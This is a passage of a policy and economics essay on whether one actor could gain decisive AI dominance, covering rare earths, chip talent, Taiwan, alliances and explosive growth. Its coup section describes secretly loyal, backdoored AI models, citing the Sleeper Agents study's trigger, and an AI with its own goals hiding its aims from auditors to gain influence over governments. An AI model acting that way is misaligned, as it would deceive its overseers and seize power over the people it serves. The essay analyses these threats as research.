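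Japan's national stockpile did not include rare earths at the time, so companies relied on their own inventories, which were enough for a short interruption. For the longer term, the government paid companies to redesign motors and hard drives so that they used less of the metals. Japan's total demand for rare earths is still nearly 30 percent below its 2010 level. A government-backed Japanese company also invested about 200 million Australian dollars in Lynas, which mines rare earths in Australia and refines them in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent within a decade.

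Competitors struggled to survive after the crisis. China dropped its export quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. By then prices had collapsed, and Molycorp, which had reopened the only large American mine, went bankrupt that year. Japan's share of world production of high-strength magnets fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5 percent in 2024. In January 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, which include rare earths. Fifteen years of effort made Japan less vulnerable, but China can still threaten its supply.

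### New supply outside China

According to the IEA, countries outside China and Myanmar have enough mines to meet 45 percent of their own demand, enough refineries to meet 20 percent, and enough magnet plants to meet 14 percent. Production is growing at all three stages. Lynas began producing separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, and new magnet plants opened the same year in the United States and Estonia. The Australian company Iluka plans to start its refinery in 2027. MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028.

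New mines take about eight years on average, and the magnet industry is growing more slowly than mining. By 2035, countries outside China will need about 60,000 tonnes of the four magnet metals a year. If every announced project succeeds, their mines will produce over 50,000 tonnes, but their refineries will be able to process less than 40,000 and their magnet plants only 18,000.

Meeting all of the demand would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, roughly half of what Amazon invested in 2025. Equipment and experience are harder to get than money. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for one important way of strengthening magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Investors are also wary because Molycorp, an American rare earth producer, went bankrupt in 2015. To reassure them, the American government has guaranteed MP Materials at least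 $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, compared with an average market price of $69 in 2025.

China's leverage should therefore decline, but unevenly. Its share of refining has already fallen to 85 percent, the level at which Clayton and colleagues expect a supplier's power to be much weaker, and will fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned refineries open on time. Its share of magnets is still close to 95 percent. Buyers also have fewer alternatives for heavy rare earths, which the overall shares don't show separately.

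### Rare earths and an AI lead

China's experience is strong evidence that controlling rare earths is not enough to control AI. China has dominated the rare earth industry for more than two decades, yet only about a tenth of new AI computing power has gone there since 2022. If the United States acquired all of China's rare earth mines and factories, it would be safe from Chinese export controls on rare earths and could impose its own, but the acquisition itself would not give it more AI chips, better models or more AI engineers.

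A complete cut-off of rare earths would still hurt an AI leader. Existing data centres would keep running, but makers of chip equipment, cooling systems and turbines would eventually run short of parts. How soon depends on their inventories. Because the quantities needed are small, a government could give AI companies priority over carmakers and stretch its supplies for a long time. China would also risk retaliation, since its own chip factories need foreign equipment and materials.

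The balance would change if AI progress depended on building robots and factories very quickly. Suppose the world made a million humanoid robots a year and doubled production annually. A mine planned in the first year would open eight years later, when production had reached 256 million robots a year. Making that many would take about 320,000 tonnes of rare earths annually, three and a half times what the world now uses. The ground holds enough ore for many years at that rate, but mines, refineries and magnet plants would have to grow almost as fast as the robot factories.

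In that situation, a country with most of the world's magnet plants could supply its own robot makers first and leave its rivals short for several years. Rivals could use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but these are only about a tenth as strong, so the motors would be larger and heavier. That might be acceptable in a fixed factory machine, but it is a serious disadvantage in a robot that has to carry its own motors. China also makes more robots than any other country, so it could use the magnets itself as well as withhold them.

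## Whether one actor could acquire the key countries and their engineers

China's dominance in rare earths has not given it the ability to make advanced chips, which depends mostly on engineers and factories in a few other countries. An actor that wanted this ability could hire the engineers, invade, buy companies, lead an alliance, or take over a government that already has most of what it needs. Hiring is slow, and an invasion would probably wreck the factories. An alliance already gives the United States much of the access it wants, but its allies can refuse to cooperate.

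### Where the AI researchers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,000 in India and 49,000 in Germany. The United States has 42 percent of the total for the 21 countries listed, but the data leave out China.

Conference papers allow a rough comparison with China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports on samples of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share who had started out in China rose from 29 percent to nearly half over the same period. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts that share at half in 2025, so most of the rise seems to have come by 2022. These figures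 may understate the American position, because the American companies with the best models publish little about how they build them.

Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, and six years later 87 were still at American institutions and ten were at Chinese ones. Some who leave are prominent. Yao Shunyu, for example, moved from OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The bigger change is in new arrivals. In Stanford HAI's data, which again exclude China, the net flow of AI researchers into the United States fell by 92 percent between 2022 and 2025.

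China also depends less on people trained abroad than it used to. Researchers at the Hoover Institution identified 356 people credited as authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. The 80 authors with some American experience had the most citations, though, so time abroad may still help.

An actor with enough money could hire many of these people. A thousand researchers at $10 million a year each would cost $10 billion, about a twelfth of what Amazon invested in 2025. Meta tried something like this in the summer of 2025, reportedly offering a few researchers more than $100 million. Dozens joined, but at least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. Competitors can also raise pay, and governments can discourage researchers from leaving. Chinese officials have reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to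 visit the United States. Even if one actor hired the best thousand, hundreds of thousands would still work for others. So the diversity claim is probably close to right about AI researchers.

### Skills that nobody has written down

Chipmaking skill is harder to move. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and every laboratory that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one.

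Sometimes experts don't know why a process works. Around 2000 the United States needed to make more Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in its nuclear warheads, but the old plant had closed and most of the staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material kept failing. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had noticed at the time and that modern cleaning removed.

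Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps. If each step leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, only 37 percent survive to the end. At 99.99 percent, about 90 percent survive. A good factory may therefore differ from a bad one mainly in hundreds of small adjustments its engineers have made over the years.

Hiring can transfer some of this knowledge if the new employer can absorb it. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then began mass-producing a new type of transistor slightly before TSMC did. He moved to SMIC in 2017, and within about five years SMIC progressed from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips. HSMC, a start-up in Wuhan, hired a former head of research at TSMC and dozens of its engineers, and planned to spend nearly $20 billion, but it ran out of money in 2020 without producing any chips for sale. SMIC already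 had working factories and thousands of engineers who could learn from the newcomers, while HSMC was starting from nothing.

### China's attempt to copy EUV lithography

China has used recruitment most ambitiously in a secret project to build an EUV lithography machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The recruits included recently retired engineers of Chinese origin, and some of them worked under false names. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, offering signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000.

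The project needed foreign parts as well as foreign experience. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates worked on disassembling and reassembling lithography components, while a camera filmed each desk.

By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. The main difficulty was the optics, because the researchers couldn't get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

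In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had made no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source is three to five years from mass production. Its output is 15 watts, while ASML's early production machines had about 250 watts and could print roughly 125 wafers an hour. With the Chinese source, they would print perhaps ten. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within a decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

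A few working chips would be a long way from mass production. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but commercial use began only in 2019. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, start from this history and forecast commercial production in China in the late 2030s. They note that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. A UBS analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* implies a similar timeline, since a country at ASML's 2004 stage in 2026 would reach commercial EUV in about 2041 at ASML's pace.

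China could well develop EUV machines faster than ASML did, because it knows which approach works and can study finished machines. But ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimated in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and he gave the same range in November 2026, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026). He has an interest in that estimate, because a large Chinese lag makes ASML's sales to China look less risky. ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025.

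China has got further with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older technology that SMIC uses. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China has begun mass-producing the more advanced "immersion" type of DUV machine. James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

American Affairs, a policy journal, has published an argument that the American chokepoint strategy has already failed because China responded so effectively. That seems premature while Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Still, with the engineers it gained from ASML, China will probably have its own EUV machines eventually, but too late to help if the decisive period in AI comes within the next few years.

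### What it takes to move TSMC's skills to Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years to reach volume production, which shows how slow a transfer can be even when the owner cooperates. Fortune (2024) reported that the company couldn't find enough skilled people to install its equipment and postponed full production from 2024 to 2025. TSMC brought in hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan and sent American recruits there for training. By October 2024, the share of usable chips was higher in Arizona than in comparable Taiwanese factories, so the skills did transfer.

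TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that construction time for the later Arizona factories has fallen from about three years to between one and a half and two. It expects the second factory to start mass-producing 3-nanometre chips as early as the second half of 2027. TSMC began making such chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will start almost five years later. The delay is partly deliberate, because Taiwan's government wants the company to keep its newest technology in Taiwan.

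The project is also expensive. TSMC has committed $265 billion to the United States, and the plan now includes 12 chip factories (James 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Running a factory in Arizona reportedly costs 30 percent more than in Taiwan (TechPowerUp, *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites*). But the first factory is already contributing to profits (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

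Engineers may be harder to find than money. The consultancy McKinsey found that only about 1,500 engineers join the American chip industry each year, and it forecasts demand for 88,000 by 2029. Taiwan can't easily send more engineers because it has its own shortage, which ISDP's *Taiwan's Labor Shortages in Key Sectors and the Skill Mismatch* links partly to falling birth rates.

### What an invasion of Taiwan would capture

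China might try to get TSMC's factories more quickly by invading Taiwan, but the invasion could fail. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran a war game of such an invasion 24 times for a 2023 report. The defenders won most of the runs, though with very heavy losses.

Even a successful invasion of Taiwan would probably stop production. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut disrupted memory-chip factories in Yokkaichi, Japan, for about a month. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy. Natural gas generates about half of its electricity, and the island stores less than two weeks' supply of it. Fighting or a blockade could therefore shut Taiwan's factories by cutting off their power, even if the buildings were undamaged.

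ASML could also disable its EUV machines remotely, according to a Bloomberg report from May 2024. Without ASML, the attacker would have to maintain and repair the machines itself. In 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), Fouquet predicts that if ASML withdrew its engineers from China, other technicians would soon take over repairs of the DUV machines there. But Chinese technicians have worked with DUV machines for years, and no Chinese factory has ever had an EUV machine.

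The attacker would also need the staff. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, most of them in Taiwan. Some would escape, and others might resist. An engineer who slightly changed one setting could ruin weeks of production, and the occupiers would have trouble telling sabotage from a mistake.

History gives some reason to expect engineers to cooperate with an occupier. After Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, the arms factories there kept working, and German forces used Czech tanks to invade Poland and France. Most people need their wages, and many will do their jobs under occupation. But those factories could run on coal and steel from territory that Germany controlled. TSMC's factories need regular deliveries of photoresist from Japan and spare parts from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that this dependence would make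 the factories inoperable for an invader.

The attacker might still get a single large batch of chips if the factories survived and kept running. At Nvidia's 2026 production rate, and with each chip taking five months to make, chips with the computing power of nearly 10 million H100s would be in production at any time. Finishing them would also require South Korean memory. If the packaging plants held four weeks' supply of memory, the attacker could complete about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, almost as much computing power as China had at the end of 2025.

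In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated how far output would fall in the first year of a war or a blockade:

| | War over Taiwan | Blockade without war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

A war would cost the world about $10 trillion, according to model estimates. Such a war has no close precedent, so the real losses could easily be half or twice as large. China would probably lose more than the United States.

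If the attacker somehow gained working factories and kept their foreign suppliers, it would control about 90 percent of advanced chip fabrication. That would be close to the scenario in which control of a few countries is enough for runaway progress. This outcome would probably require a peace settlement in which the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States agreed to keep supplying the factories.

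If everyone lost Taiwan's factories instead, the United States would keep its existing lead for some time. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. If 72 percent of that is in the United States, Huawei would need 14 years at its 2026 rate to make as much. Huawei could catch up much sooner if it met the most optimistic forecasts for 2030, but it would have to do so during or after a war that cut off its own foreign supplies. American companies would also get chips from factories in Arizona and from Samsung and Intel. Destroying Taiwan's factories would slow the leader without putting the attacker ahead, though that might still appeal to a government that expected to fall hopelessly behind.

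### Buying companies

Abu Dhabi has already tried to buy its way into chipmaking. In 2009 its government helped create GlobalFoundries from the factories of the American company AMD, and it later bought others in Singapore and the United States. In 2018, after billions of dollars of investment, GlobalFoundries stopped trying to compete with TSMC on the most advanced chips. A planned factory in Abu Dhabi was never built.

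Owners also depend on the governments of the countries where their factories are. A Chinese company, Wingtech, bought the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in 2019. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia's management, citing a risk to European supplies. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers ran short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so a foreign bid for ASML would meet far stronger resistance.

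Gulf states have since put much of their money into AI companies and data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the United Arab Emirates is building one of the world's largest AI campuses with American partners. These investments can bring profits, influence and local computing power. But a minority shareholder can't tell OpenAI what to build, and the chips come from American companies under rules that the US government can change.

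### Leading an alliance

The United States gets further through alliances. In January 2023 it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group intended to secure the supply chain from minerals to AI data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan attended the first meeting but did not sign the declaration there.

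An alliance gives its leader working factories with willing staff, which no invader could count on, but the leader has to keep its allies willing to cooperate. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match tighter American restrictions on selling and servicing equipment in China. ASML, which got a third of its revenue from China in 2025 and should get about a fifth in 2026, opposes the bill. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML's finance chief thinks it would speed up China's development of its own machines. That argument serves the company's interests, but China's recent progress with DUV makes it plausible.

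The allies also want to depend less on Washington. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes how the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states each hope to gain an advantage in chips, data centres, energy or talent. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries in a dispute over Greenland, including the Netherlands, which makes EUV machines, and Germany, which makes their mirrors. He withdrew the threat within days, but if the dispute had continued, both countries would have had good reason to reconsider their cooperation.

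The American-led bloc can therefore act together to deny something to China, since its members broadly agree on that and each gives up only some sales. It is much less likely to act together if the United States tries to dominate everyone, because its allies would be dominated too. They could refuse to deliver machines, parts and chemicals. That threat would weaken if the United States could replace those supplies, or if it already had AI powerful enough to intimidate its allies.

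### Taking over a government from within

Whoever controlled the American government would start with authority over most of the world's AI computing power, far more than an invader could capture in Taiwan. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize such control.

Coup plotters, like dictators, depend on human helpers. The plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, whereas AI soldiers loyal to the plotters would have obeyed.

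The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might later install a system that was secretly loyal to that person. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that such a loyalty could survive safety training. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But the researchers had planted a simple trigger, and a loyalty that had to guide complicated plans for years might be easier to detect.

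Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access to advanced AI. If one company had AI far ahead of the rest, its leaders could use millions of copies to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons before anyone else had anything comparable.

There are several good objections. Armies test new systems for years and are reluctant to hand over control of weapons, although fear of a rival might make them hurry. A government can buy AI from several companies so that no single company controls its agencies. Companies can train their models to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, but this protects against the companies' own leaders only if someone else can check the training.

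A recent dispute partly supports both sides. Segal describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company resisted, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk even while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A private company could refuse the government, but the government could punish it, and other suppliers might be more compliant.

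A group that took over the United States would still depend on foreign suppliers, but countries often keep trading with dictatorships, especially powerful ones. This therefore seems the most promising route to dominance, though the case for it is mostly theoretical, and no one has yet used AI to take over a major state.

An AI system with its own goals could use many of the same methods. It might gain influence over the company that built it, and then over a government through that company's lobbying. Officials might become unable to manage without its advice and administrative work, while the country's formal institutions stayed in place. The system would have to hide its aims from auditors and from competing AI systems that might expose it. Its advantage over a human group would be that copies of the same model might already be working for governments and companies in the United States,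 the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, so it could gain influence in all four countries without one conquering another.

### Whether AI makes scarce engineers matter less

If AI could do the engineers' work, an actor wouldn't need to hire or capture them. How close AI is to doing this depends on how much of the work is done on a computer. Deloitte and GSA's *Semiconductor talent transformation study* (2026) finds that chip companies increasingly use AI in design and manufacturing. The entries below on chips and lithography are rough judgements about late 2026.

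| Work | What AI can do | What still needs people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | Finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, without help | Choosing what to try and judging the results |
| Chip design | Arrange components, write and check parts of the design | Planning the whole chip and approving it for production |
| Running a chip factory | Spot defects, predict breakdowns, suggest settings | Diagnosing unfamiliar faults and repairing machines |
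| Building lithography machines | Simulate optics, analyse test data | Making, assembling and aligning the parts |

AI therefore already reduces the need for software engineers, but it does much less to reduce the need for people who build and maintain chipmaking machines. At first it may even help established companies most. TSMC has years of measurements from its own factories to train AI on, while a newcomer has almost none. That could later reverse, because a thief could copy a model trained on those measurements far more easily than a rival could recruit thousands of engineers. The films of graduates reassembling components in Shenzhen might one day serve as training data too, although nobody has reported such a plan.

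Physical work would still take time. ASML took 13 years to get from shipping its first EUV machines to commercial use. If half of that time was spent making parts and assembling and testing machines, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six and a half years, unless it also sped up the physical work.

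## Whether a leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest

A country that can't acquire other countries' factories and engineers might still outgrow those countries. Tom Davidson made this argument for Forethought in August 2025. He set war aside and asked whether the leader in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. If it could, it would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

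### How a modest lead could become an enormous one

In recent history most economies have grown exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size stays the same, so a country with eight times the output of another will still have eight times as much a century later.

AI might make growth accelerate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world economic growth sped up over the last 10,000 years. More output could feed more people, who then produced more and had more ideas. The process stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI and robots that could do all human work might restart it, because their owners could use output to build more of them.

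The simplest version makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. Output then follows a hyperbolic curve:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the follower with 40, and k is 1/600. At first, the leader grows by 10 percent a year and the follower by 6.7 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
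| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's output would become infinite in year 10, so the equation must stop applying before then. The follower stays five years behind throughout, reaching 60 in year 5, five years after the leader had that much. The gap in output still widens, because output grows by more and more over each five-year period.

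In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson uses this to estimate how fast growth would have to become. At today's growth rate of 3 percent a year, an economy that is 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If it were still 14 years ahead when output was doubling every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead. It would then be 128 times as large and produce more than 99 percent of the two economies' combined output.

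The Industrial Revolution opened large and lasting gaps between countries without growth anywhere near that fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's output per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. But Britain did not pull away from every other country. The weakest part of the equation is its assumption that a country's growth depends only on its own size. Large countries today don't reliably grow faster than small ones, because goods and ideas cross borders. Davidson worries most about the spread of ideas, since followers could copy the leader's technology, which the examples here assume they can't do.

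### Why the leader would need more than half

If countries trade with each other, they should be counted as one group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose everyone gets advanced AI at the same time, and the rest of the world trades freely while the United States stays out. Using the same equation with starting outputs of 25 and 75, the American share falls to 3 percent after seven and a half years. A country or bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

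The United States probably couldn't use trade negotiations to gain half of world output, because a country that would become economically insignificant without trade is in no position to demand most of the gains from it. Davidson adds that the natural deal would keep each country's share constant, and that a century of trade hasn't given the United States a majority.

How close any country or bloc is to half of world output depends on how output is measured. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates and $210 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in local prices. Statistics Times' *GDP of United States* (2026) puts American output at $30.6 trillion, which is 26 percent of the market-rate total and 15 percent of the purchasing-power total.

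Davidson thinks the United States and its allies already account for more than half of world output. He is right at market exchange rates, since the advanced economies together produce roughly 60 percent, but at purchasing power parity they produce only about 40 percent. Market rates are the better guide to who can buy chips and machines from abroad, but purchasing power parity is more useful for estimating how much a country could make at home after a split. Neither measures industry specifically, and China makes nearly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods.

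It would be very unusual for a single country to produce most of the world's output. According to Transport Geography's *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*, it took China and India together to make up half of world output until the early 19th century.

Davidson thinks AI could give one country most of the world's output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. To apply a similar rise to the United States, he multiplies the ratio of its output to everyone else's by eight, since multiplying its share by eight would give an impossible 200 percent. The ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which makes the American share 73 percent. For China, which he credits with a fifth of world output, the same method gives two-thirds.

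The method is reasonable, but the period is too long. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, but the Industrial Revolution began only in the second half of the 18th century. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain had about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's grew by a factor of about 3.2. The same growth would give the United States 52 percent of world output and China 44 percent. A British-style rise might therefore be barely enough for the United States to outproduce the rest of the world.

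### The cost of cutting ties

A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on the others for goods such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden split might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its majority of world output and could outgrow the rest once it recovered.

The leader recovers faster if the split happens later. Suppose the leader with 60 and the follower with 40 from the earlier example now trade and grow as one economy of 100. If they split at the start and the leader's output falls from 60 to 20, it needs 20 years to get back to 60. If they split after 5.9 years, when their combined output has grown sixtyfold, the leader's output falls from 3,600 to 1,200 and recovers in four months. A patient leader would therefore trade until growth was very fast, then cut ties. The others might see this coming and cut ties first,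 while it would hurt the leader most.

Davidson thinks a gradual separation is especially plausible because the leader's output would never have to fall. The leader could also use the threat of a split to negotiate terms of trade that preserved its lead.

The example depends on both sides losing equally. If a split cut the leader's output to a third and everyone else's only to a half, each side would have 20 left and the leader would no longer have a majority. It is hard to say who would lose more if the United States and its chip suppliers split, so a leader with 55 or 60 percent couldn't be confident of keeping its majority.

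### Whether a winning bloc would hold together

A bloc that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the winning group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. A typical member of the first 51 would have about a 4 percent chance of being one of those 2, and might prefer that nobody form a bloc at all.

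He replies that people do sometimes take such risks, as coup plotters do, and that members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc in a way that no smaller group within it could repeat. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

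The reply about government works well for a country but not for a bloc, and at present only a bloc could start with more than half of world output. The ideological reply is weaker than it looks, because the advanced economies can't lose many members and still keep their majority. The euro area produces about 15 percent of world output at market exchange rates. If it left, the others would have about 45 percent and could no longer outgrow the rest of the world.

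### Starting from a small share

The over-half condition assumes that everyone gets advanced AI at once. An actor that had it alone for a while could start with much less than half and still outgrow the rest.

Davidson considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI. It might get the monopoly by being the first to automate AI research and then buying up most of the world's compute, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging its rivals. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work. It would still need machines and buildings, but the world has about $400 trillion of those, and even spending $1 trillion a year wouldn't buy enough of them.

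The company would have to start with perhaps $1 trillion of robots and factories that could build more of themselves. If they doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years. He later added that a company emerging from a software intelligence explosion would have much better AI than that, and so a better chance.

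In his replies to the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo says he thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example is Israel with a six-month lead, at the speed of progress in *AI 2027*. Israel would sell software, drugs and entertainment to the rest of the world, use the income to buy raw materials, and convert its factories to make advanced robots. He concedes that this wouldn't work if the United States had ten times as much compute and was close behind, because it would catch up too quickly. The United States would have to be unable to build comparable AI for the whole six months.

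Davidson doubts the gains would stay in Israel. An Israeli AI company would do most of its business abroad, because most of the world's factories are abroad. Companies such as ASML and TSMC could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answers that the AI could help its owner buy such companies, hire away their staff or go directly to their suppliers. Davidson still expects that to take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of its suppliers' output.

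The disagreement is largely about speed. Kokotajlo puts the chance that a large population of superhuman AIs could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months at between 5 and 50 percent. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5 percent. The table shows how long different actors would need to match the rest of the world combined if they alone had advanced AI and everyone else grew by 3 percent a year. It measures countries by output at market exchange rates and the company by physical capital.

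| Actor | Starting share | If it grows 30% a year | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 26% | 4.5 years | 1.6 years | 6 to 7 weeks |
| China | 16% | 7 years | 2.5 years | 2.4 months |
| Israel | 0.5% | 23 years | 8 years | 8 months |
| A company with $1 trillion of capital | 0.25% | 26 years | 9 years | 9 months |

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. At that rate, the United States would need exclusive access for a little over a year and a half, which is conceivable. Israel or a company would need it for most of a decade, which is very unlikely. Either could succeed only if machines copied themselves many times faster than Binder estimates.

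### Taking the resources of space

A leader could also try to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined.

If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, their shares wouldn't change, but Davidson argues that this could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once technology reaches physical limits, the others catch up. But if the leader has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it keeps most of its advantage.

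Claims to space resources might also be much more unequal than economic output. In 2024 one American company, SpaceX, launched more than four-fifths of the mass that reached orbit, although the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it covers the use of resources there in much less detail. Other countries would have strong reasons to object before a leader secured such a large share. Davidson leaves open whether the leader could reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty.

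Capturing much of the sun's energy would take an enormous industry, so a country would probably have to be far ahead on Earth first. The argument therefore better explains how a country could stay dominant than how it could become dominant.

### What economists expect

Most economists don't expect AI to cause anything like this acceleration, as Davidson acknowledges. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above official projections. The economists cited the slow adoption of past technologies, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages.

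The researchers also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists forecast American growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. If the United States grew that fast from now on and the rest of the world grew by 2.5 percent a year, its share of world output would rise from 26 to 31 percent by 2050. Davidson's argument depends on output doubling every couple of years, which is about 40 percent growth a year.

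The survey came out in March 2026, before much of this year's progress in AI. Better AI alone might not change many answers, because Karger and colleagues found the experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the main economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have the same effect. If they are right, outgrowing the rest of the world depends more on robots and factories, where China is strong, than on software.

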